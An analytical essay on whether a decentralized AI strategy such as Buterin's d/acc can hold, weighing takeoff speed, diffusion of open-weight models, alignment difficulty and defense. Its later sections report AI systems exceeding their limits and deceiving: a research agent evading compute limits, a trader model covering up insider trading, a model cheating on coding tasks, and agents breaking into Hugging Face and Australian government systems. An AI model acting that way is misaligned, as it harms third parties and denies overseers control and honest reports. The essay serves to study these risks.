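# Can the conditions for a decentralized AI strategy hold together?

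## What a decentralized AI strategy is and what it depends on

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks. If they succeed, far more capable systems may follow. Those systems could escape human control, give terrorists new weapons, lead to war between states that fear falling behind, or let a small group rule everyone else. Writers on AI governance use "strategy" to mean a broad plan for getting through this transition without disaster.

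A decentralized AI strategy is a plan in which safety comes from many actors with comparable means, rather than from a single actor that secures the outcome. Many developers build advanced AI, and many people and organizations use it to protect themselves against whatever others do. Courts can still make developers pay for damage, and governments can still require tests before a release, without anyone being in charge of the whole system. A world with five AI companies is still centralized if one of them has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all the others.

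A decentralized AI strategy has two main alternatives. In the first, a dominant state or coalition builds the most capable systems before anyone else and uses its lead to stop others from building dangerous ones. Bertrand Russell proposed something similar for the atomic bomb in 1945, suggesting that the United States use its temporary superiority to force disarmament on every country that would not join its alliance. The second is an international halt, in which governments jointly stop work at the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) until researchers know how to continue safely. A decentralized strategy has no dominant power to enforce rules and no halt to give researchers more time, so its supporters have to count on favorable circumstances instead. Most of the argument about the strategy is about those circumstances.

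### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The fullest statement of the idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) was partly a reply to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants nearly every kind of technology to advance faster. Buterin shared much of the movement's enthusiasm, but he also thought that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and he disliked that too many of the usual remedies meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He named his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

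Under d/acc, people speed up technologies that make protection easier relative to attack, and prefer those that work without a large central protector. Buterin sorts these technologies into physical defense, defense against disease, computer security, and "info-defense", meaning tools that help people judge contested claims. The political benefit is that the state has less reason to coerce people. If computers are secure, police have less reason to invade privacy to catch hackers, and if vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

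Buterin extends this to politics in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025). He holds that any decentralized, democratic or liberal order "thrives best when defense is easy". Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. His main examples are places that mountains protect: Switzerland, with its powerful cantons, and Zomia, the highland region whose stateless societies the anthropologist James C. Scott described. He contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe.

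These cases illustrate the claim more than they test it. Buterin credits Switzerland's survival partly to clever politics, and mountains that stop armies don't stop hackers or viruses. Easy defense can also protect tyrants. Castles are a defensive technology, and Buterin says he does not want the kind of defense that medieval lords had. So his claim requires protection to be easy for ordinary people, not only for the powerful.

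In the 2025 essay, he illustrates the strategy with a story about a new virus that appears in 2042. Owners of pocket air testers download an update that lets the device detect the virus, open-source instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks, and filtered indoor air already slows the spread. About 60 percent of people wear a mask or stay home when their tester tells them to, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink without a lockdown. This outcome depends mostly on the assumption that people had installed the filters and bought the testers before the virus appeared.

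Buterin explains d/acc by dropping one of its three commitments at a time. He says that pursuing decentralized AI and rapid progress without prioritizing defense may avoid dictatorship by a rival faction, but offers no solution to a world that favors attackers, with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He adds that this position also has no good answer to AI systems displacing humans as a whole.

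Giving up decentralization instead leads to central control for the sake of safety, which is the general form of the rival dominant-state strategy. He objects that the danger often comes from the center. He cites Covid, where government-funded research may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization (WHO) took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the virus is still disputed, and he presents the research only as a possible cause, but the WHO example does not depend on it.

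Dropping acceleration leads toward something like a halt. Buterin thinks that delay does too much harm, since technology has on balance done people so much good, and that it is unstable, because cheaters would plausibly get ahead. He grants that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far. But the instability argument also applies to his own plan, because a state or company that ignores the preference for defensive technology can get ahead in the same way. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin replies that people can steer technology on purpose, citing the recovery of the ozone layer as one example. Governments achieved that through the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, which is a rather centralized instrument.

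Buterin reports that the objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They said people could build all these defenses if they had fifty years, but human-level AI is perhaps three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so people would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin accepts enough of this argument to favor liability rules and, as a fallback, a temporary hardware pause.

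### Where the surveys of strategies place it

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues distinguish nine visions, which differ in how far governments are involved, how centralized AI development is, and how states relate to one another. Decentralized development could therefore, in principle, go with heavy or light government involvement. Delaney and colleagues judge the visions against three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and the concentration of power in a small group. They also identify uncertainties that affect the choice between visions, including the pace of AI progress and how far AI will transform geopolitics. Some policies, such as better cybersecurity at AI companies, look good under almost every vision. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable to anyone who wants to preserve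 a balance of power, as supporters of decentralization probably do.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a harsher assessment. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a halt, and it describes four scenarios and rates the risk of each. "Lock-in" here means that a harmful order, such as a global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

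| Scenario in Barnett and Scher | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Light-Touch, in which private companies develop AI and the government intervenes little, is the closest of the four to a decentralized strategy. The paper describes it as roughly the present situation and calls it "extremely unsafe". According to the paper's ratings, moving from a US National Project to many private projects raises the risk of misuse from low to high, lowers the risks of war and lock-in from high to mid, and does not reduce the risk of loss of control. The paper doubts part of this improvement, because several developers can coexist with enormous economic inequality and someone trying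 to seize power can still use extortion. The ratings are the judgments of two people who already prefer another option.

Barnett and Scher see three ways in which Light-Touch might end well. One actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage and impose control on the rest, the major powers could reach a verifiable agreement, or democratic countries could build defensive technology good enough that other people's AI no longer threatens them. Only the third outcome leaves the world without a central authority over AI, and they connect it with Buterin's proposal. They argue that all three outcomes require alignment to be relatively easy and defensive technology to hold against rogue actors, and they expect neither condition to be met.

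Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any AI project that goes too far. The strategy depends on keeping AI scarce, so it is less decentralized than it first appears. Security at the leading projects has to be good enough to keep the systems away from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to monitor and disrupt the projects. Wide access to the same systems would upset this balance among a few states.

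### Taking the conditions away one at a time

No author appears to have listed all the conditions under which a decentralized strategy works. Barnett and Scher name two, easy alignment and adequate defense. Buterin's essays discuss defense, the spread of technology and the shortage of time, but don't present them as a set of requirements. Together, these arguments give four conditions. Removing each one in turn while keeping the other three shows what it contributes.

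In a slow takeoff, AI takes years to go from roughly human-level to far superhuman, so institutions can react while it happens. The shorter the takeoff, the more it matters how long others take to get what the leader has. Rivals who trail by six months will be well into their own takeoff when the leader finishes a three-year one, but if the takeoff lasts a month, they will not have started, and the leader can decide whether they ever will. One actor may therefore control the outcome even if capability spreads quickly by ordinary standards. Takeoff speed is separate from how soon advanced AI arrives, since a slow takeoff could begin next year and a fast one could begin in thirty years.

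Suppose takeoff is slow but diffusion is not fast, meaning that a new capability does not spread from its first developer to many others soon after it exists. The leader doesn't overpower the rest in a single leap, but it stays ahead year after year and turns its lead into money and military strength. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin worries that the methods that let OpenAI serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees could let a board of five hold a country down. Those customers use the capability without possessing it, since the maker of a rented model can withdraw it. Of the four conditions, fast diffusion comes closest to being required by definition, because diffusion is how many actors come to have comparable means. Buterin expects diffusion in the long run, and guesses in *d/acc* that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.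 Whether five years counts as fast depends on the speed of the takeoff.

Easy alignment means that ordinary developers can make AI systems reliably do what they intend, without more effort or expense than they will accept. Without it, each new developer adds risk, and a decentralized strategy brings in as many developers as possible. Suppose each of $n$ developers independently has a probability $p$ of producing a system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1 percent, for illustration, that chance would be about 90 percent with ten developers and about 37 percent with a hundred. Developers who copy one another's methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so adding more of them would add less risk than this calculation implies.

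A supporter who objects that many obedient systems could contain one that escaped is assuming the condition under discussion, that those systems really are obedient. It would also help if regulators could allow only safe systems, but Barnett and Scher argue that current methods cannot reliably tell aligned AI from misaligned AI.

Alignment here means intent alignment, in which the system tries to do what its operator wants, even if the operator is a terrorist. So even when the other three conditions hold, the strategy needs defense to keep pace, with protection against each AI-enabled attack in place before the attack becomes widely available. Without that protection, every new user is a possible attacker. States can deter one another by threatening to retaliate, but Barnett and Scher point out that this does not work on suicide terrorists, so defenders have to be able to stop each kind of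 attack. They think biological weapons will be much easier to make than to defend against. Buterin is counting on the opposite, with defenses such as filters and air testers. If he is wrong, then by his own account decentralization will fail too, because frightened people will accept a protector.

### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. Oxygen is necessary for a fire, but a room full of oxygen does not burn by itself. Removing conditions one at a time can support only the claim that each is necessary. If all four are, then the chance that the strategy succeeds is at most the chance that all four hold together:

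$$P(\text{success}) \le P(\text{slow takeoff, fast diffusion, easy alignment and adequate defense})$$

The right-hand side is a joint probability, and it takes some care to estimate because the conditions are probably not independent. For instance, if alignment is hard, defensive AI is also less reliable.

The claim that all four conditions are necessary also has weak points. Two equally advanced developers might go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and developers who know that alignment is hard might voluntarily hold back. In each case something else makes up for the missing condition, so it is safer to say that a decentralized strategy needs the four conditions or good substitutes for them.

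The claim that the four conditions are sufficient is harder to defend. Two great powers with slow, widely shared, obedient AI and sound protection against terrorists could still go to war with each other. Buterin argues in *My techno-optimism* that a human giving orders to a superintelligent machine knows less and thinks less well than the machine, so wherever there is competition, societies in which humans step back will outperform those in which humans keep making the decisions. A decentralized world is competitive by design, so people could hand over control a little at a time, each for a sensible reason, even if all four conditions held and no system disobeyed.

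## How slow takeoff and fast diffusion are defined and measured

Writers on AI use "slow takeoff" for anything from a few years to several centuries. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A takeoff lasting the several years that a decentralized strategy needs would be moderate on his scale.

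Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff by economic output instead. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. At the recent growth rate of about 3 percent a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano argues that very powerful AI will exist some years before incredibly powerful AI, and that the weaker systems will already speed up growth a great deal.

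A simple model shows when this definition would call a takeoff fast. Suppose people produce 1 unit of output a year, AI can fully substitute for them, and AI output $a$ grows by a factor $g$ every year. Total output first doubles within a year when

$$1+ga = 2(1+a), \quad \text{so} \quad a=\frac{1}{g-2}$$

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling starts once AI produces as much as people do. Over the previous four years, total output has grown from about 1.01 to 2 times human output. Even slight growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff is barely slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Total output has risen by only about 12 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast.

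The tenfold case may still involve years of steady technical progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy split into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part can grow for a long time while it is too small to affect total GDP much, then dominate within a year or two. GDP can therefore jump even though technology advances slowly, which gives governments that watch GDP little warning. A takeoff might also not show up in GDP at all if an AI system seized power before it had much effect on the economy.

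Another approach is to measure the time between two levels of automation, for example from AI that can do a substantial part of the economy's work to AI that can do all of it. A narrower version covers only AI research, from the first systems that greatly help researchers to systems that can replace them. This narrower period can end much earlier, since a few companies could fully automate their own research while most hospitals and factories worked as before.

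None of these definitions requires progress to be smooth, and gradual progress, meaning progress without sudden jumps, can still be very quick. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, accepts that there will be no sudden jump. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares the group's forecast to Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point, though "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". So evidence that AI has improved without jumps does not show that institutions will have time to react. That depends mostly on how long the capability gain takes. Christiano's measure is mainly useful as a sign of whether institutions will notice the gain while it happens.

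### The pace at the frontier

The most widely cited measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon of models released since 2023 had doubled every 131 days.

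The estimate depends a good deal on the tasks. METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. With the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent, which made the trend line steeper. The starting year matters too. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling about every 110 days), against roughly threefold before 2024. It expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of spending on computation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late and skip others, so a gap in the chart is not evidence of a slowdown.

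METR updated its results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned the same day that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

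Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, presses this objection with data from inside AI companies. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about four hours in early 2026 at an 80 percent success rate. At the same success rate on real internal work, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some difference, because it measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or about 20 months at a four-month doubling time. But Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.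 If that continues, takeoff will be slower than METR's chart suggests.

A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines scores from many benchmarks. In data that Epoch AI, a research institute, published in May 2026, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 scores 147.3 and its GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026 scores 159.4, a gain of about 12 points in a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 percent success. By that rule, the two models are about 2.4 doublings apart, or one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's estimates. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures use tasks that a computer or an answer key can score.

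Public models may also lag well behind what companies have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing yet to a measurement of the research version of takeoff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still directed the work. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think greater spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

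In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi points out that public models alone could support the view that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend appears only when unreleased internal models are included. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI research has been partly automated in at least one company, but world output is growing far more slowly than the 19 percent a year needed to double in four years. Takeoff may therefore seem to have started if it is measured by AI research but not if it is measured by GDP.

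### Access, adoption and production

"Diffusion" also has several meanings. It can mean access, when other people can rent a model from its maker or download it; adoption, when people and organizations change how they work because of it; or production, when others become able to build their own frontier models. A capability can spread quickly in one of these ways and hardly at all in the others.

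If only three firms can produce a model that anyone can download, access has spread almost completely but production has not spread at all. The firms cannot take back the copies that people already have. Adoption might still take years, since a hospital that downloads the model has to test it, connect it to patient records and train its staff. If the firms stop publishing new models, everyone else is left with the last release, and their lag grows by a month every month.

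Access is enough to count as fast diffusion if the question is who can use a capability for attack or defense today, but not if it is whether power will stay spread out, because in the hard case three firms decide whether everyone else gets the next capability. That case therefore meets the condition only while the firms keep publishing or others can replace them.

Something like this case already exists. In measurements from spring and summer 2026, the leading open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) came from a few Chinese companies, among them Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. More developers may be able to produce such models, though, because catching up takes less computation than leading. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, less than two points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates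 that training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. A country or company willing to stay half a year behind may not need as much computation as the leader.

The lag behind the frontier also depends on the user's hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. An organization with its own servers can therefore have quite a different lag from a person with a gaming computer.

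### How far open-weight models trail

Most measurements of diffusion concern access to open-weight models. Besides Epoch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far these models lag behind the frontier, by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reported a similar study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks. The table gives the lag each found.

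| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI), 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability (ECI), January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
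| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

For the May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the most recent frontier model it had plausibly matched. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. The average lag under this generous test is four months, but it rises to six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher.

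Epoch gives two more reasons the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models. The Indian Express account of METR's investigation mentions three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that matches the model four months after its release is seven months behind.

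The range in the AISI estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected real network. AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so on its figures the gap is narrowing. On Epoch's general measure, the gap has widened slightly, from three months to four. The two institutions test different abilities, so these trends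 don't contradict each other.

All these figures measure how far an open-weight model trails the older closed model it matches. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows how much of the gap to the current frontier this can miss. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on an Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already had 60. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, similarly judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. If the frontier has just jumped, open-weight models could take much longer to reach it than the measured lag. AISI observed such jumps with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and says that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them.

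### Lag, gap and doubling time

Takeoff speed and diffusion are connected by simple arithmetic. Suppose the frontier's time horizon $H$ doubles every $D$ months, so that $H(t)=H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$. A follower with a lag of $L$ months can do now what the frontier could do $L$ months ago. The ratio between the two horizons is

$$\frac{H(t)}{H(t-L)} = 2^{L/D}$$

Counted in doublings, the capability gap is therefore $G = L/D$, and

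$$L = G \times D$$

A follower one doubling behind the frontier lags by four months if capability doubles every four months, and by eight months if it doubles every eight. Slower progress therefore slows diffusion in calendar time, unless followers also narrow the gap. When progress is fast, a short lag can mean a large gap. A follower four months behind has half the frontier's horizon if the doubling time is four months, but only a sixteenth if it is one month.

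The Lyptus Research study found that the cyber horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trailed by 5.7 months, a gap of one doubling. Epoch's average gap in general capability is 8 ECI points, or 1.6 doublings by the rule of thumb that Naam reports. At a four-month doubling time, this implies a lag of 6.4 months, close to the six months from Epoch's stricter test.

The formula assumes steady exponential growth and a follower who retraces the leader's path. When the frontier accelerates, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. Horizons also depend on how much computation a user can afford. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) instead of two million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at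 the study's rate, which is nearly twice the measured lag between open and closed models. The gap in capability between two people using the same downloaded model may therefore be larger than the gap between the makers of two different models.

### Slow progress or fast diffusion?

Few authors expect slow takeoff with fast diffusion, and the best-known dispute about AI's pace is between two other combinations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect the world gradually because adoption is slow. They argue that benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, so faster progress in methods matters less than it seems, and that caution and regulation limit deployment in high-stakes settings. They surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individual behavior or outcomes, such as criminal reoffending,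 and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that development has speed limits too. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but safety concerns stretched this process over two decades. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies won't allow AI developers to scale up quickly. Publishing many more AI research papers doesn't guarantee new ideas either, because researchers crowd around popular ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate AI research gradually, without a single moment at which it begins to improve itself.

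The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. On limits to the speed of AI progress, the group argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI's need for two decades of data reflects inefficient learning that may not last. It expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years.

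The adoption figures give some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That is fair for shopping, but changing how a hospital or a power company protects itself takes more than occasional questions to a chatbot. The figures also date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly count individual users, so they are weak evidence of how many firms have reorganized their work around AI.

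The two sides also mean different things by diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write about adoption in high-stakes work, which can be slow even if everyone has access to the best models. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. Such adoption could be very fast without giving anyone else comparable capabilities, and could even widen the leaders' advantage. So a supporter of decentralization cannot simply combine slow progress from one account with fast diffusion from the other.

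Slow takeoff and fast diffusion are even harder to combine because a gap of the same number of doublings lasts longer when progress is slower. In AI Futures Project's world, doubling times are short, so even followers several doublings behind would get each capability soon. In Narayanan and Kapoor's slower world, they would wait longer. With a doubling time of eight months, a lag of four months would require followers to stay within half a doubling of the frontier, closer than the one to 1.6 doublings implied by the 2026 measurements. That could happen if progress slowed because every developer hit the same technical obstacle, since followers would keep catching up while the leader was stuck.

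## How easy alignment and adequate defense are defined, and what the evidence shows

A follower that catches up with the frontier also has to make its new systems do what it intends. For a decentralized strategy, this is easy only if the alignment methods that work for a leading developer like OpenAI this year also work on next year's more capable models, cost no more than smaller rivals will pay, and still work for developers who skip half the steps.

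To pass the capability test, alignment methods have to work on the systems people are building, not only on weaker ones. Samuel Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) describes two standards: a method could work on systems of any intelligence, or just long enough to produce an aligned system that reduces the danger from everyone else's AI, for instance by improving computer security or doing alignment research. The lower standard suits a centralized strategy, because a leader with one such system can use it to stop others from going further. Under a decentralized strategy nobody can stop them, so the methods have to keep working on whatever the most ambitious developer builds next, unless defenders can withstand the failures.

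A method passes the cost test if developers under commercial pressure use it anyway, despite the money and researchers' time it takes, the releases it delays and any usefulness the model loses. For some methods, the benefits to developers outweigh these drawbacks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings, makes the model more useful as well as better behaved, so even a developer with no interest in safety has a reason to use it. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, Martin's follow-up, argues that checking whether a method worked takes far more resources as alignment gets harder. Good scores on tests of truthfulness are enough if alignment is easy, but even long, realistic simulations may give false reassurance if it is hard.

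Decentralization adds the carelessness test, which requires that even the least careful developer with a capable model ends up with an aligned system. A single project can choose careful people, and if they succeed it doesn't matter that others would have failed. With many developers it does. Suppose each developer's care is a random score, spread evenly between 0 and 100. The expected score of the least careful of $n$ developers is

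$$\frac{100}{n+1}$$

which is 50 for one developer, 20 for four and 1 for ninety-nine. A method that needs a score of 30 has a 70 percent chance of working in a single project, and will almost certainly fail somewhere among ninety-nine. Rules that keep the worst developers out would raise the minimum, but someone has to enforce them.

A method can pass the other two tests and fail this one. Martin's follow-up describes an AI system built to automate scientific research that tried to get around limits on its computing power and download software libraries without authorization. Its objective rewarded finishing research but didn't limit its use of resources. The system didn't hide what it was doing, and its developers noticed. Martin thinks ordinary human feedback would have prevented the problem, but developers have to apply it carefully.

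### Intent and broader values

Martin's follow-up, like the easy alignment condition, takes intent alignment as the goal. A system aligned with broader values would also weigh the interests of people other than its operator. If a company wanted advertisements that conceal a drug's side effects, an intent-aligned system would write them, while a system with broader values would refuse.

Commercial models are somewhere in between. They mostly follow their developer's intentions, which usually include obeying users up to a point. A chatbot that refuses to help with a cyberattack may therefore still be intent-aligned, with the developer rather than the user as its operator. A user can retrain an open-weight model and so take over the developer's role.

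The condition requires only intent alignment, so developers don't have to agree on what is good. Requiring broader values would reduce the danger from operators who mean harm, but someone would have to choose those values. If a handful of companies chose them for several billion users, the result would be fairly centralized.

Intent alignment also doesn't stop the handover of control that Buterin expects competition to cause. Martin doesn't count it as an alignment failure when a company knowingly lets a system pursue a crude target, such as this quarter's sales, because its rivals do. He notes that this can happen however easy alignment is.

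### A scale of difficulty

Martin's scale has ten levels. Each level is defined by the least sophisticated technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, and each technique builds on the ones below it. The levels fall into three groups.

| Levels | What would be enough | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary training, human feedback, or feedback that AI systems generate from written principles | Systems openly pursue a crude version of the goal |
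| 4–7 | Oversight of work that unaided humans can't judge, AI help with alignment research, tools that inspect a model's internal processes, or experiments on dangerous systems under containment | Systems behave well when they expect checks, and hide the rest |
| 8–10 | A theory worked out in advance, a replacement for deep learning, or nothing at all | Capability jumps, and methods that worked on weaker systems stop working |

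Martin orders the levels by his own judgment and suspects big jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. In 2023 he rated the techniques then in use at level 2 to 3, which was plausibly what GPT-4 needed, and warned that a slightly better model might need level 5. So a developer can meet the capability test one year and fail it the next without becoming less careful.

At level 1, even superhuman systems do the commonsense version of what people ask, so alignment could pass the carelessness test, though a reckless developer can still train a system to make money unconditionally. Levels 2 and 3 need diligent feedback over a wide range of situations, which a small company might skimp on. From level 4 upward, the least careful developer would have to run a research program that the most careful ones haven't finished. Alignment is therefore easy enough for a decentralized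 strategy only at roughly the first three levels, and perhaps not at all of those.

A technique that isn't sufficient to align a system can still make it appear aligned in the short term. Developers who stop at level 3 techniques when alignment requires level 6 would see well-behaved models and conclude that they had finished.

### The case that alignment is already easy

Scientists disagree about where alignment falls on this scale. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that alignment is probably hard if developers keep struggling with deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose). It is probably easier if fixes for these problems keep working as models grow.

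Some alignment researchers argued in late 2025 that models were becoming aligned by default. More training had mostly produced models that followed their developers' intentions better, and when a model misbehaved, the situation often implied that somebody wanted it to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a model play a stock trader under pressure from its managers and told it about a coming merger. The model traded on the inside information and covered it up, but it almost never did so when the instructions strongly discouraged it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) cut a model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 percent by training it with a lie detector that reads its internal activity. The optimists also pointed out that people can read models' written reasoning and that nobody had caught a model planning to take over the world. If that continued, developers could use each aligned model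 to help supervise the next.

The evidence was mixed even then. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time, although the prompt told it to report such tasks instead. Instructions reduce bad behavior, but here clear instructions did not eliminate it.

### Unauthorized actions in 2026

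The most serious incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their cyber skills. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded that sandboxing, or running a model in a closed-off computing environment, should not be its only means of containing highly capable models. It has since tightened its requirements for training, testing and releasing them.

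On a hopeful reading, the agents were pursuing a good score too literally, which would be a level 1–3 failure. Martin compares such failures to software bugs, which developers can fix with quick patches and incident reports if progress isn't too fast. But even if that reading is right, the motive is a poor guide to the damage. The agents broke into a real company, and their developer was one of the best funded in the world.

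Australia's prime minister said that in June an OpenAI agent researching Australian health spending entered a government statistics service and three other government systems after meeting obstacles, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. The service holds aggregate figures and is separate from individual patients' records. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them.

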